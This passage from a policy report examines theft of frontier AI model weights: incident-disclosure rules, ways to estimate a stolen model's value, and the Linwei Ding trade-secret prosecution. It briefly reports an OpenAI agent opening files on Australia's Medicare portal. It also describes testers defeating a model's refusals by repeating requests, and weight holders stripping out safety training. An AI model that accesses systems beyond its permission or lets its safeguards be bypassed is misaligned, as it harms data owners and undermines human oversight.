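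A company may be able to avoid this duty. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in July 2025. Companies may show by other means that they comply with the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), and the Act's own definition of a serious incident covers harms such as death and damage to health or property but does not mention weights. *EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear. The duty applies when the "involvement" of the model led to the breach, so a company's lawyers could argue that a model is not involved in its own theft if a spy simply copied it with a stolen password. The brackets around "self-" suggest that the drafters meant to include thefts by outsiders, so this argument would probably fail, but the dispute could use up the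 five days.

If a signatory did report a theft from an American laboratory, officials in Brussels would know about it, even though the company would not have to tell state officials in California or New York. The code's commitment on incidents does not require the officials in Brussels to tell the public.

Only the stock-market rule is designed to inform the public. Since December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to publicly disclose any material cyber incident, meaning one that a reasonable shareholder would probably consider important. A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, and it must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The filing must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effects, but it doesn't have to say who was responsible. The Attorney General can postpone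 the filing for 30 days if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety, then for another 30 and, in extraordinary national-security cases, for 60 more. Any delay beyond these 120 days would need the SEC's approval.

On 9 August 2025, the networking company F5 learned that a state-backed intruder had been inside its systems for a long time and had taken some of the source code of its main product. The Justice Department approved a delay in public disclosure on 12 September, and F5 disclosed the theft on 15 October, 67 days after discovering it. F5 blamed a nation-state but did not name it.

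It could be unclear whether a theft of weights counts as "material". Alphabet, Google's parent company, earns most of its money from advertising and would still have its model after a theft, so its lawyers could argue that shareholders had lost little. Anthropic would find that hard to argue, because its models are its business. Anthropic has only recently filed for a listing, and OpenAI was still private during all of the incidents described below. A company that sells shares to the public must also disclose material facts in its prospectus, and investors can sue if it leaves one out. A laboratory that knew of a theft before its listing would therefore take a large legal risk by hiding it.

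### What companies did about earlier incidents

In early 2023 an intruder got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details of the company's technology. Executives told the staff that April and also told the board. According to The New York Times, which revealed the intrusion in July 2024, the executives did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners, and that he was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

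The executives may have been right about him, but they reached that conclusion themselves and then used it as a reason not to call the agency best placed to check it. None of the five rules existed at the time, and probably none would have forced them to act differently, because the intruder did not reach the systems that held the models, nobody was hurt, and OpenAI had no listed shares.

Two incidents in 2026 involved AI systems rather than stolen weights, but they show how slow disclosure can be when a company controls the information. In June an OpenAI agent opened files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, at least ten weeks later, though some of that time may have passed before OpenAI noticed. Google confirmed a May incident involving its Gemini model only after a press report in September. Google's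 parent, Alphabet, is a listed company, so it presumably didn't regard the incident as material.

OpenAI called in the FBI much faster when its staff found the recorder in a conference room in the autumn of 2026. Hugging Face also disclosed the July attack on its systems within days. Both companies were victims with little to be ashamed of, and planting the recorder was an obvious crime with a suspect to arrest. A laboratory that lost its weights would also be a victim, but it would have to admit that its security had failed.

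### Would a theft stay secret?

An AI company would have several reasons to keep a theft quiet. Banks, hospitals and government departments give these companies sensitive data, and they would ask whether the thief had taken that too. Investors might value the company less if someone else had its main asset. The company would also be reluctant to announce a theft that could turn out to be a false alarm.

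Governments have their own reasons to keep a theft secret, such as protecting the source that told them of it. Investigators may want to watch the intruder without revealing that they have detected the intrusion. Officials could also share what they know with the company on condition that it says nothing, which would give it a respectable reason for the silence it already wanted.

But other pressures bring incidents to light. The American government may disclose a theft to win public support for sanctions or a new law, and it named Chinese companies over distillation in 2026. A rival or a security firm might recognise the stolen model in someone else's product. People also talk to journalists. The press revealed the 2023 intrusion and the Gemini incident, and in the Nvidia affair of 2026 the existence of a classified memo became public.

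The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI gives a very rough idea of how long a secret lasts. The company had perhaps 400 employees when executives told them, and the story appeared about 15 months later, which is one leak per 6,000 person-months. At that rate, a secret known to 50 people would last about ten years. But a foreign state's theft of a frontier model would be much bigger news, and if each person were ten times as likely to talk, the secret would last about one year. This estimate rests on one case and a guess, but it suggests that the number of people who know matters a lot, and a laboratory would need dozens of engineers just to investigate and replace its compromised systems.

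The law gives insiders only limited help. SB 53 protects employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the danger must be catastrophic, with a threshold of fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The law does not protect contractors, or employees who report to journalists.

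The best argument that the public would learn of a theft of weights is that it would be too large for a company to keep to itself, as OpenAI did with the breach of its internal forum. The FBI and several other agencies would probably become involved, followed by the congressional committees that oversee them, so more people would know. As more laboratories list their shares, their executives would face lawsuits or worse for hiding a theft. F5 disclosed its breach within ten weeks, even though the government had allowed it to wait. But the known cases leave out any theft that a company has successfully hidden.

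If a laboratory discovered that a foreign state had its weights, the public would probably find out within a year or two. A theft is much more likely to stay secret if the victim never notices it. An SEC filing wouldn't have to name the thief, and a newspaper story would probably rely on anonymous officials. Such reports might be enough to alarm people, but a clear attribution would have to come from the government.

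## Estimates of what a stolen model is worth

After a thief copies a model's weights, the laboratory still has the model but no longer has exclusive possession of it. Estimating the value of that loss requires comparing events after the theft with what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe the latter.

Officials could try four measures of a stolen model's worth: the cost of training it again, the owner's lost business, the months of lead the country loses, and the harm the thief can do that it couldn't do before.

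### The cost of training a replacement

The laboratory knows what its model cost to develop, so an official could quote that figure within hours. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars for closed models. But the amount a thief saves falls fast as others learn to build similar models for less.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 66 trillion trillion arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, though it calls that estimate speculative. It estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used about an eleventh as many to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Yet GPT-5 scores 150 and Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Some of Moonshot's saving may have come from distillation, and computing power is only part of the cost. Still, five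 months after GPT-5 came out, a competent laboratory could apparently build something close to it for far less than OpenAI paid.

For other thieves the training bill is too low. A state with no frontier laboratory could not have built the model at any price.

### Sales and market value

If an intelligence service keeps the stolen model for its own analysts, no company loses customers to it. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee's short blog post on the motives for such a theft, argues that even a thief who wanted to sell access would struggle, because a state like Russia lacks the chips to match OpenAI's prices and the victim could outcompete the thief by releasing its best model.

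Chinese developers already undercut American ones with their own models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, compares the cost of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28. If an American company's sales fell after a theft, an official would have to separate the effect of the theft from that of cheaper Chinese competitors.

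If the victim were publicly traded, the fall in its share price would give an estimate within minutes of disclosure, but that fall would also reflect the embarrassment, lawsuits and new rules that investors expected. Share prices can fall without any theft, too. According to 80,000 Hours, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value in one day in January 2025 after DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, though nobody had shown that DeepSeek had stolen anything.

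A company's value may depend little on keeping its model weights secret. Z.ai, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of $65 billion on 17 July 2026, according to CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards institute NIST. A month earlier, Z.ai had published the weights of its best model for anyone to download. Investors were evidently paying for its staff and its future models. American laboratories sell access to closed models, so they have more to lose, but nobody can say what share of their value depends on the weights of one model. Courts value stolen secrets by their own rules, and only once there is a defendant.

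### How many months of lead

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said in June 2026 that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China in AI, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

Most estimates count the months between the release of the best Chinese or open model and the release of the American model it roughly matches. Epoch AI matches models using its index, and CAISI (2026) uses its own set of tests. UK AISI measures only hacking ability. It gives models 70 short tasks and has them attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

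| Who measured | Which models | Abilities tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
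| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on long attacks |

Part of the spread comes from the rule for deciding that one model has caught up with another. Because test scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random resamples of the results. It counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model wins in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This generous rule gives a gap of four months. Requiring the open model's score to be strictly higher would give six. Dividing the average difference of 8 points on the index by the American frontier's rise of 14 points a year gives about seven.

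The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, DeepSeek presented V4 as roughly equal to American models that were only a few months old, while CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Developers could not have trained on two of the nine tests CAISI used. The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda, and a government institute could well have a reason to report that America is comfortably ahead. But Epoch, which has no such reason, also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that its own estimate of the gap is therefore too small.

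These estimates all compare publicly available models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, so the American companies very probably have far better models in-house than the ones they sell. The gap that matters for a theft therefore depends on whether the thief takes a released model or an internal one.

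Estimates also change sharply with each release. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported on 17 July that Moonshot's new Kimi K3 might have eliminated the lead of six to twelve months that American officials had counted on. Later that month, British and American government testers found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Estimates can differ even for a single model. NIST put GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August, about four months behind (The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*), while Epoch put it six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5 (Tom's Hardware, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026). The latter article, from late November, suggests that the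 gap could grow to nine months as Washington makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips abroad and American laboratories make distillation harder.

Some well-known figures give the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage rather than in months. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index put the difference between the two countries' best models at 2.7 per cent. Bloomberg's research arm put it at 6 per cent, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. On the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, the leading American model had 65 points in late November and the leading Chinese one had 47, or 28 per cent fewer. These percentages depend on how each scale works, and converting them into time requires knowing how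 fast scores on that scale rise.

### A worked example

Suppose the American lead is six months, both countries improve at the same steady pace, and a Chinese intelligence service steals the best American model on 1 January. Without the theft, Chinese laboratories would have matched that model on 1 July. The copy is therefore six months ahead of their own best model on 1 January, three months ahead on 1 April, and no better on 1 July. The American lead falls to zero on the day of the theft, but the company keeps improving its models and is six months ahead again by July.

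Any delay greatly reduces the thief's benefit. If it needs two months to find chips and get the copy running, it starts on 1 March with a four-month advantage, which lasts four months. The average advantage multiplied by its duration is 18 for a thief who starts at once (three times six) and 8 for one who starts in March (two times four), so a two-month delay removes more than half the benefit. A thief with few chips also has to choose between running the copy and training its own next model. Chinese companies already face this choice. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that Z.ai allegedly postponed releases because it could not get enough advanced chips.

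A model is worth more to the thief if it is stolen before its release. If the owner would have kept it in-house for another three months, the thief gets a model nine months ahead of its own work, and the same calculation gives about 40.

All of this changes if the stolen model is good at AI research. If it doubles the speed at which the thief's laboratories work, they need three months instead of six to build a model as good as the one they stole. After that, the stolen model gives them no extra speed, because their own model would help them just as much. The American company has meanwhile moved three months further on, so its lead shrinks from six months to three and does not grow back. In general, the remaining lead equals the original lead divided by the speed-up. A model that made research a quarter faster would leave a lead of almost five months. Banerjee imagines a future model that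 makes research five times as fast, which would leave about five weeks.

The owner regains its whole lead within six months if the stolen model does nothing for research, but permanently loses part of it if the model speeds research up a lot. In this simple calculation, the thief never overtakes the owner, however large the speed-up. Banerjee thinks a fivefold speed-up would make it dramatically easier for a lagging country to leapfrog the leader. For that to happen in this calculation, the thief would need another advantage, such as more chips or a pause of a few months in the owner's training while it rebuilds its security. If research speed doubled and the owner paused for two months, its lead would fall to one month.

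Chinese laboratories would probably get much less than a fivefold gain, because researchers need computing power to run the experiments that test their ideas. A stolen model could write the code for more experiments than the laboratories have the chips to run. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

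### New danger

A company that rents out its model can monitor what customers do with it and cut them off, but it has no such control over someone who holds the weights. UK AISI found that people with access to the weights can often easily undo safeguards such as training a model to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused hacking tasks, but AISI's testers got it to comply just by asking again a few times.

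Danger differs from the other three measures because a thief doesn't need many chips to do harm this way. One full run at UK AISI's simulated company network used up to 100 million tokens and cost about $85 with Anthropic's models at list prices. A state that could not afford to serve a million customers could still run thousands of such attacks.

UK AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to fix their software with the strongest models before attackers get anything similar without safeguards. On that view, stealing a model takes away four to seven months of that time, at least against the thief. The estimate covers only hacking, and UK AISI warns against applying it to other abilities. There seems to be no public equivalent for biological weapons. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than American models do, but that finding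 concerns safeguards and does not estimate a gap in months.

The added danger depends on who gets the weights. China's security services already have skilled hackers, so a better model might add relatively little to their abilities, though it would let them attack more targets at once. The danger would grow far more if the weights leaked or the thief sold them to a weaker state. Banerjee suggests that some governments might pay more than $100 million for the weights, though he doubts they are worth much to buyers when open models are only a few months behind.

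### Are weights a poor prize?

The last point is central to a wider argument against worrying too much about weights. They lose value within months, and a thief can get something similar more cheaply by downloading an open model or distilling a closed one. 80,000 Hours reports that on computing power alone, researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind, and credits distillation with closing roughly half of that gap. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also found that much of China's apparent progress relies on abilities extracted from American models. If so, distillation already advances Chinese laboratories by about as many months as the theft in the example above would. They can also repeat it with every new American model, whereas a theft may work only once, because the victim would tighten its security afterwards.

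This argument is fairly strong for models that anyone can pay to use but much weaker for models the owner withholds, because distilling a model requires being able to query it. Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic has kept Claude Mythos Preview out of general release and gives selected organisations access for defensive work. OpenAI said in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. For a state without such access, stealing the weights may be the only way to get those abilities early.

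It is unclear how long a stolen model would keep its lead over free ones. When UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, it found one of the biggest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured. In September, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from August, produced working attacks on software flaws in 12 per cent of attempts, against 14 per cent for Mythos, according to The Straits Times. If those results are representative, a thief who took Mythos in April would have been ahead of the free alternative for about four months. Astra seems to have a larger lead over GLM-5.3. The security firm Irregular found that Astra completed nine of ten simulated attacks, while GLM-5.3 completed three of 13, but the two sets of tests were not identical.

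The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* argues that the real risk is the theft of models that laboratories are still developing or use only in-house. That agrees with the arithmetic above, since those models are the most advanced and could speed up research before outsiders know they exist. Outsiders cannot tell by how much, so losses from the most serious thefts are the hardest to estimate.

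Closing the easier routes to catching up makes the weights more valuable. If American laboratories stopped distillation completely, the gap might grow towards the 13 months that computing power alone would predict, and a stolen model would help for about twice as long. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted against distillation and evasion of chip export controls. Anthropic would gain commercially from both, but if it is right, the same policies would give Beijing a stronger reason to steal. *AI Security Priorities* claims that a theft could wipe out potentially years of advantage, which is well beyond the current estimates in the table, where the widest gap is 14 months.

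Chinese models could also become targets for theft, now that Alibaba withholds the weights of its flagship model. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and the draft might also restrict the use abroad of language models that officials consider "world-leading". Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks hacking in the Asia-Pacific region, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets. An American laboratory would learn little from a model six months behind its own, but the CIA might want to know what a secret Chinese model can do. A third country with no frontier laboratory would gain from stealing either an American or a Chinese model.

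### The figure on the first day

On the day of disclosure, the only firm number an official would have is the laboratory's training bill, which would have little bearing on what the country lost. By the evening, a fall in a share price might imply a much larger loss, but nobody could say how much of the fall the theft itself caused. The official could describe what the model can do but could not put a number on the danger.

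The best available measure of the loss is time. For a model already on sale, an official could say "about six months", with a range of four to eight. NIST publishes its methods, so a government could show where the figure came from. The range assumes that the stolen model would not speed up research much. The six months would count from the date of the theft, so some or all of them might have passed by the time the public heard of it. For an unreleased model, the official would have to add the months the company had held it back. Only the company would know that number, and it might not want to reveal how far ahead it was.

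Critics could quickly dispute the estimate by citing Stanford's 2.7 per cent or the latest Chinese release. Many people would also wonder why six months should alarm them. Sacks addressed that question when he gave his own estimate of the lead, saying that "every month counts."

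## Court cases on stolen AI technology

Officials can publicly say who stole a technology and what was taken, but prosecutors have to prove both in court, where defense lawyers can challenge the evidence. No publicly known prosecution has concerned the weights of a frontier model. The closest is the American case against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied documents about the computers Google uses to train its models. A jury found in January 2026 that he had done it to benefit China, but seven months later the judge ruled that prosecutors had not proved this.

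### Theft and economic espionage

Both offences come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 and concern trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that the owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. The weights of a closed model would almost certainly qualify. The offences differ mainly in what the thief must have intended or known, as the charges against Ding in the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) set out.

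| What prosecutors must prove | Trade-secret theft (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Stealing, copying, passing on or knowingly receiving a trade secret | The same |
| Who was to benefit | Anyone except the owner, and the benefit must be economic | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent, and any benefit will do |
| Harm to the owner | The thief intended or knew that the theft would injure the owner | Not required |
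| Link to trade | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | Not required |
| Maximum penalty per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

A company counts as a foreign "instrumentality" if a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates it. A state-owned supercomputer maker would count, but an ordinary private start-up in Shanghai would not.

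Ding asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the espionage charges before trial, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused, Courthouse News reported, writing that the word "espionage" in the title of section 1831 did not change its text, which requires no contact with a government. Someone who steals in the hope of pleasing the Chinese government can therefore be guilty even if no one in that government ever learns of the theft. This makes a conviction for economic espionage weaker evidence that a state was behind the theft. A conviction shows whom the thief meant to help, but only evidence about the state's own people can show that the state was involved.

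The theft charge also fits poorly if a spy copied weights only for an intelligence service's analysts to use, because prosecutors would have to argue that the service gained economically, perhaps by avoiding the cost of training a model. Section 1831 fits that case better, but it requires proof of a link to a foreign state.

### What Ding took and how Google found out

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software that helps AI chips run efficiently in its data centres. He copied text and images from confidential documents into the Notes application on his work laptop. From 21 May 2022 until May 2023, he converted these notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account. Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories, which covered Google's own AI chips, the machines built around those chips and around chips bought from others, the software that makes thousands of chips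 work as one supercomputer, and a specialised network card. None covered model weights. Ding took know-how, which is closer to what RAND calls algorithmic insights than to a finished model.

Prosecutors eventually counted 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages. That is far less data than a terabyte of model weights, so limits on outgoing traffic that might stop someone from stealing a model would not have prevented the theft of these documents.

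While he was copying, Ding was looking for work in China. In June 2022 a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for training large AI models, and he applied to MiraclePlus, a well-known Chinese start-up programme. In November he presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, promising on a slide to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

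Google missed the first of two chances to catch Ding in early December 2023, when its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 more files, according to The Wire China's account of the trial. Some contained information about employees, so the staff suspected that he was about to leave and poach colleagues. An investigator called him on 8 December, not realising that he was in China. Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case. Ding had given his badge to an intern, who swiped it at the office to make him appear present, and Google did not notice that his laptop was in China at the time.

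Google got a second chance to detect the theft on 28 December 2023, two days after Ding resigned, when someone outside the company told it about his presentation in Beijing. Google's staff searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was 19 months old. Google went to the FBI on 5 January 2024, and agents broke down his door the next day. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January.

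Google's witnesses said that its systems record about six million uploads and downloads a day, and that copying text into Notes had removed the authors' names and folder locations its software used to spot confidential material. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific". He may be right, but Google is among the world's better-equipped companies, and it learned of the theft because the thief had publicised it on stage.

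### From four counts to fourteen

The first charges came about ten weeks after the tip. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) listed more than 500 files and four counts of trade-secret theft, but no espionage counts. Eleven months later, prosecutors replaced it with an indictment that had seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret, and raised the number of files to more than 1,000.

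At Ding's trial in January 2026, prosecutors relied on 105 documents. The defence argued that these were not trade secrets, because over 160,000 Google employees could open many of them and Google had already published some of the information in patents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The defence also argued that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell any of them. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them.

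Most of the evidence linking Ding to the Chinese state came from the autumn of 2023. He met Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, and officials of a government-run industrial zone in Chongqing. His list of prospective customers included the state-owned supercomputer company Sugon and a think tank under a Chinese ministry. He also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he would help China's computing infrastructure reach an international level. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he intended to benefit two entities that the Chinese government controls.

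The jurors took about three hours to convict him on all 14 counts. An FBI assistant director called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

### Why the judge overturned the espionage verdicts

Every count covered acts between June 2022 and 17 April 2023. To convict Ding of economic espionage, the jury had to find that he intended or knew during those months that the Chinese state would benefit. His dealings with state bodies came roughly five months after that period.

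Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that at a hearing in June 2026 Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors answered that a jury could reasonably conclude he had planned to work with state bodies since May 2022. They added that in December 2023, after the meetings, Ding had downloaded the documents from his personal account to his personal laptop, which they called part of the same crime. Chhabria thought the theft was already complete by April. He said prosecutors had never told the jury that the December download was itself a theft, which they needed to do to win an espionage conviction based on it. Ding's lawyer agreed, saying prosecutors could have fixed this with a few sentences.

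On 29 June Chhabria refused to overturn the theft verdicts or order a new trial, and deferred his decision on the espionage counts. On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, which a judge may do after a guilty verdict only if no rational jury could have reached that verdict on the evidence. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria wrote that there was no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. By the end of 2023 Ding had only "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Miller (2026) reports in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* that Chhabria called it a "rare criminal trial" in which prosecutors won a conviction without enough evidence on one element.

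The timing problem in the ruling came largely from how prosecutors drew up and argued the case. Section 1831 also covers passing on and possessing secrets, so they could have charged Ding separately for what he did in December. A case against an insider who copied weights at the request of a Chinese intelligence officer would not have this problem, provided that investigators found the messages. An insider who copied the weights first and looked for a buyer afterwards might be in Ding's position.

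The distinction between helping a government and making money from it is harder to assess. A person who sells a supercomputer to a state-owned company surely knows that the company will benefit, so the Justice Department has an argument on appeal. But if higher courts agree with Chhabria about what counts as evidence of intent, they will treat sales to many Chinese buyers of stolen technology as commercial rather than as help to the government. Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, add that a defendant's ineptitude can also undermine the proof, because it is difficult to show that he knew he would help a foreign state when his own company barely functioned.

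### Whether Google lost anything

Federal judges start a sentence from guidelines that they must consult but need not follow. Trade-secret theft begins at offence level 6, and the judge adds levels for the victim's loss, using the actual loss or the loss the thief intended, whichever is greater. These are the ranges for a first offender under the table in force when Chhabria sentenced Ding, before any other adjustment:

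| Loss | Levels added | Recommended prison term |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 to 6 months |
| More than $550,000 | 14 | 33 to 41 months |
| More than $25 million | 22 | 78 to 97 months |
| More than $150 million | 26 | 121 to 151 months |

The offence level is also at least 14 if the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. Level 14 means 15 to 21 months, even when the victim lost nothing. With the espionage counts gone, Ding's sentence depended mainly on the loss.

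Prosecutors told the jury that the documents would let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that took Google more than ten years and millions of dollars to build. A defence expert found it very implausible that anyone could rebuild even parts of the system from the 105 documents. Before sentencing, Ding's lawyers argued that he belonged in the lowest sentencing range because Google had suffered no actual loss and prosecutors could not show that he had intended any. They cited Chhabria's finding that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and appeared incapable of getting his start-up off the ground, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

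Chhabria seems to have accepted the low range of zero to six months, but on 1 September he said it would not reflect the seriousness of Ding's conduct, which he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", Mint reports. He sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google about $189,000 in restitution. Mint and Business Today (2026) report a fine of $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500.

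The restitution is the only figure from the case that resembles a measured loss, but it does not measure the value of the secrets. It repays costs that a victim can document, which may include the cost of taking part in the prosecution. Alphabet, Google's parent, was worth about $1.75 trillion when prosecutors charged Ding.

Thieves with no foreign connection have received longer sentences. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who took secrets about its self-driving cars and later worked for Uber, got 18 months and had to pay $756,499 in restitution, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. An engineer who took secrets from the chip company Broadcom to a Chinese start-up got eight months, according to the department's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. Unlike Ding, he had consulted the stolen secrets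 in his new job.

A theft of weights would probably produce a much larger legal loss. The guidelines let a judge estimate the loss from a stolen trade secret by the cost of developing it, and a laboratory can document what it spent on training. If a model cost $200 million, the theft would fall in the bottom row of the table. But a judge may choose a different measure. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld a finding of zero loss in the case of scientists who had taken research from the drug company GSK for a Chinese start-up, because prosecutors had not shown that the scientists intended GSK to lose money. A defence lawyer in a weights case would point out that the laboratory still had its model.

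### Sanctions without a verdict

The State Department took a more serious view of the theft than the court had. The judge had apparently sentenced the thief on the basis that the loss was close to nothing. Seven weeks later, on 19 October 2026, the department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related Chinese entities. It said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from a "significant theft of trade secrets", as quoted in Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

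The two positions are consistent because the legal tests differ. Officials acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023 and does not require them to convince a jury. They had first used it in February 2026, against a Russian who traded in secrets stolen from an American company, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The law covers only thefts since it took effect, so it does not apply to roughly the first seven months of Ding's uploads.

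The sanctions probably had no practical effect on Zhisuan, which Ding's lawyers had already described as defunct. MiraclePlus, which has more to lose, denied ever investing in Zhisuan and said it was in talks to have the sanctions lifted, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). American prosecutors say Ding signed over 7 per cent of Zhisuan to a company affiliated with MiraclePlus in return for capital. Both statements could be true if the affiliate made the deal or never paid. China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" to the sanctions and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

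Even then, no American official had proved that the Chinese government was involved. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes that the Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittals and Ding is appealing his theft convictions. If the department wins, the appeals court can restore the jury's verdict, the first AI-related conviction for economic espionage, without a new trial.

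### Cases that came closer to a state

The clearest conviction of a foreign state's own officer involved jet engines. Xu Yanjun worked for the Jiangsu branch of the Ministry of State Security and recruited experts from Western aviation companies, often by inviting them to give paid talks in China. When he approached an engineer at GE Aviation, the company and the FBI took over the engineer's side of the correspondence. Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018 after he travelled to Belgium to meet the engineer. A jury in Ohio convicted him in November 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The United States sent him back to China in a prisoner exchange in November 2024.

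Of these cases, the one against Xu had the strongest evidence of state involvement, because he was himself a Chinese intelligence officer. But the theft largely failed, and GE Aviation apparently lost little, because the FBI controlled what Xu received from the engineer.

The dispute over DuPont's white pigment shows how much easier it is to convict a person than a state company. In 2014, a jury convicted Walter Liew, a California businessman, of selling DuPont's secrets to Chinese state-owned companies, and an appeals court upheld the espionage convictions three years later, according to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage* (2017). Prosecutors also charged Pangang, a steel group owned by the Chinese government, in their first use of the Economic Espionage Act against a state-owned company. After about 15 years, the Justice Department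 permanently dropped those charges in the middle of the trial, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

In 2018 the Justice Department accused Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese maker of memory chips, of conspiring to steal secrets worth up to $8.75 billion from Micron, an American competitor. Jinhua's Taiwanese partner, UMC, pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020 and paid $60 million. Jinhua went to trial, and in February 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco acquitted it for lack of evidence. The Commerce Department had already done Jinhua far more harm than the prosecution by cutting it off from American equipment in the autumn of 2018, before the charges became public. As with MiraclePlus, officials punished a Chinese company on their own finding, without a court ruling.

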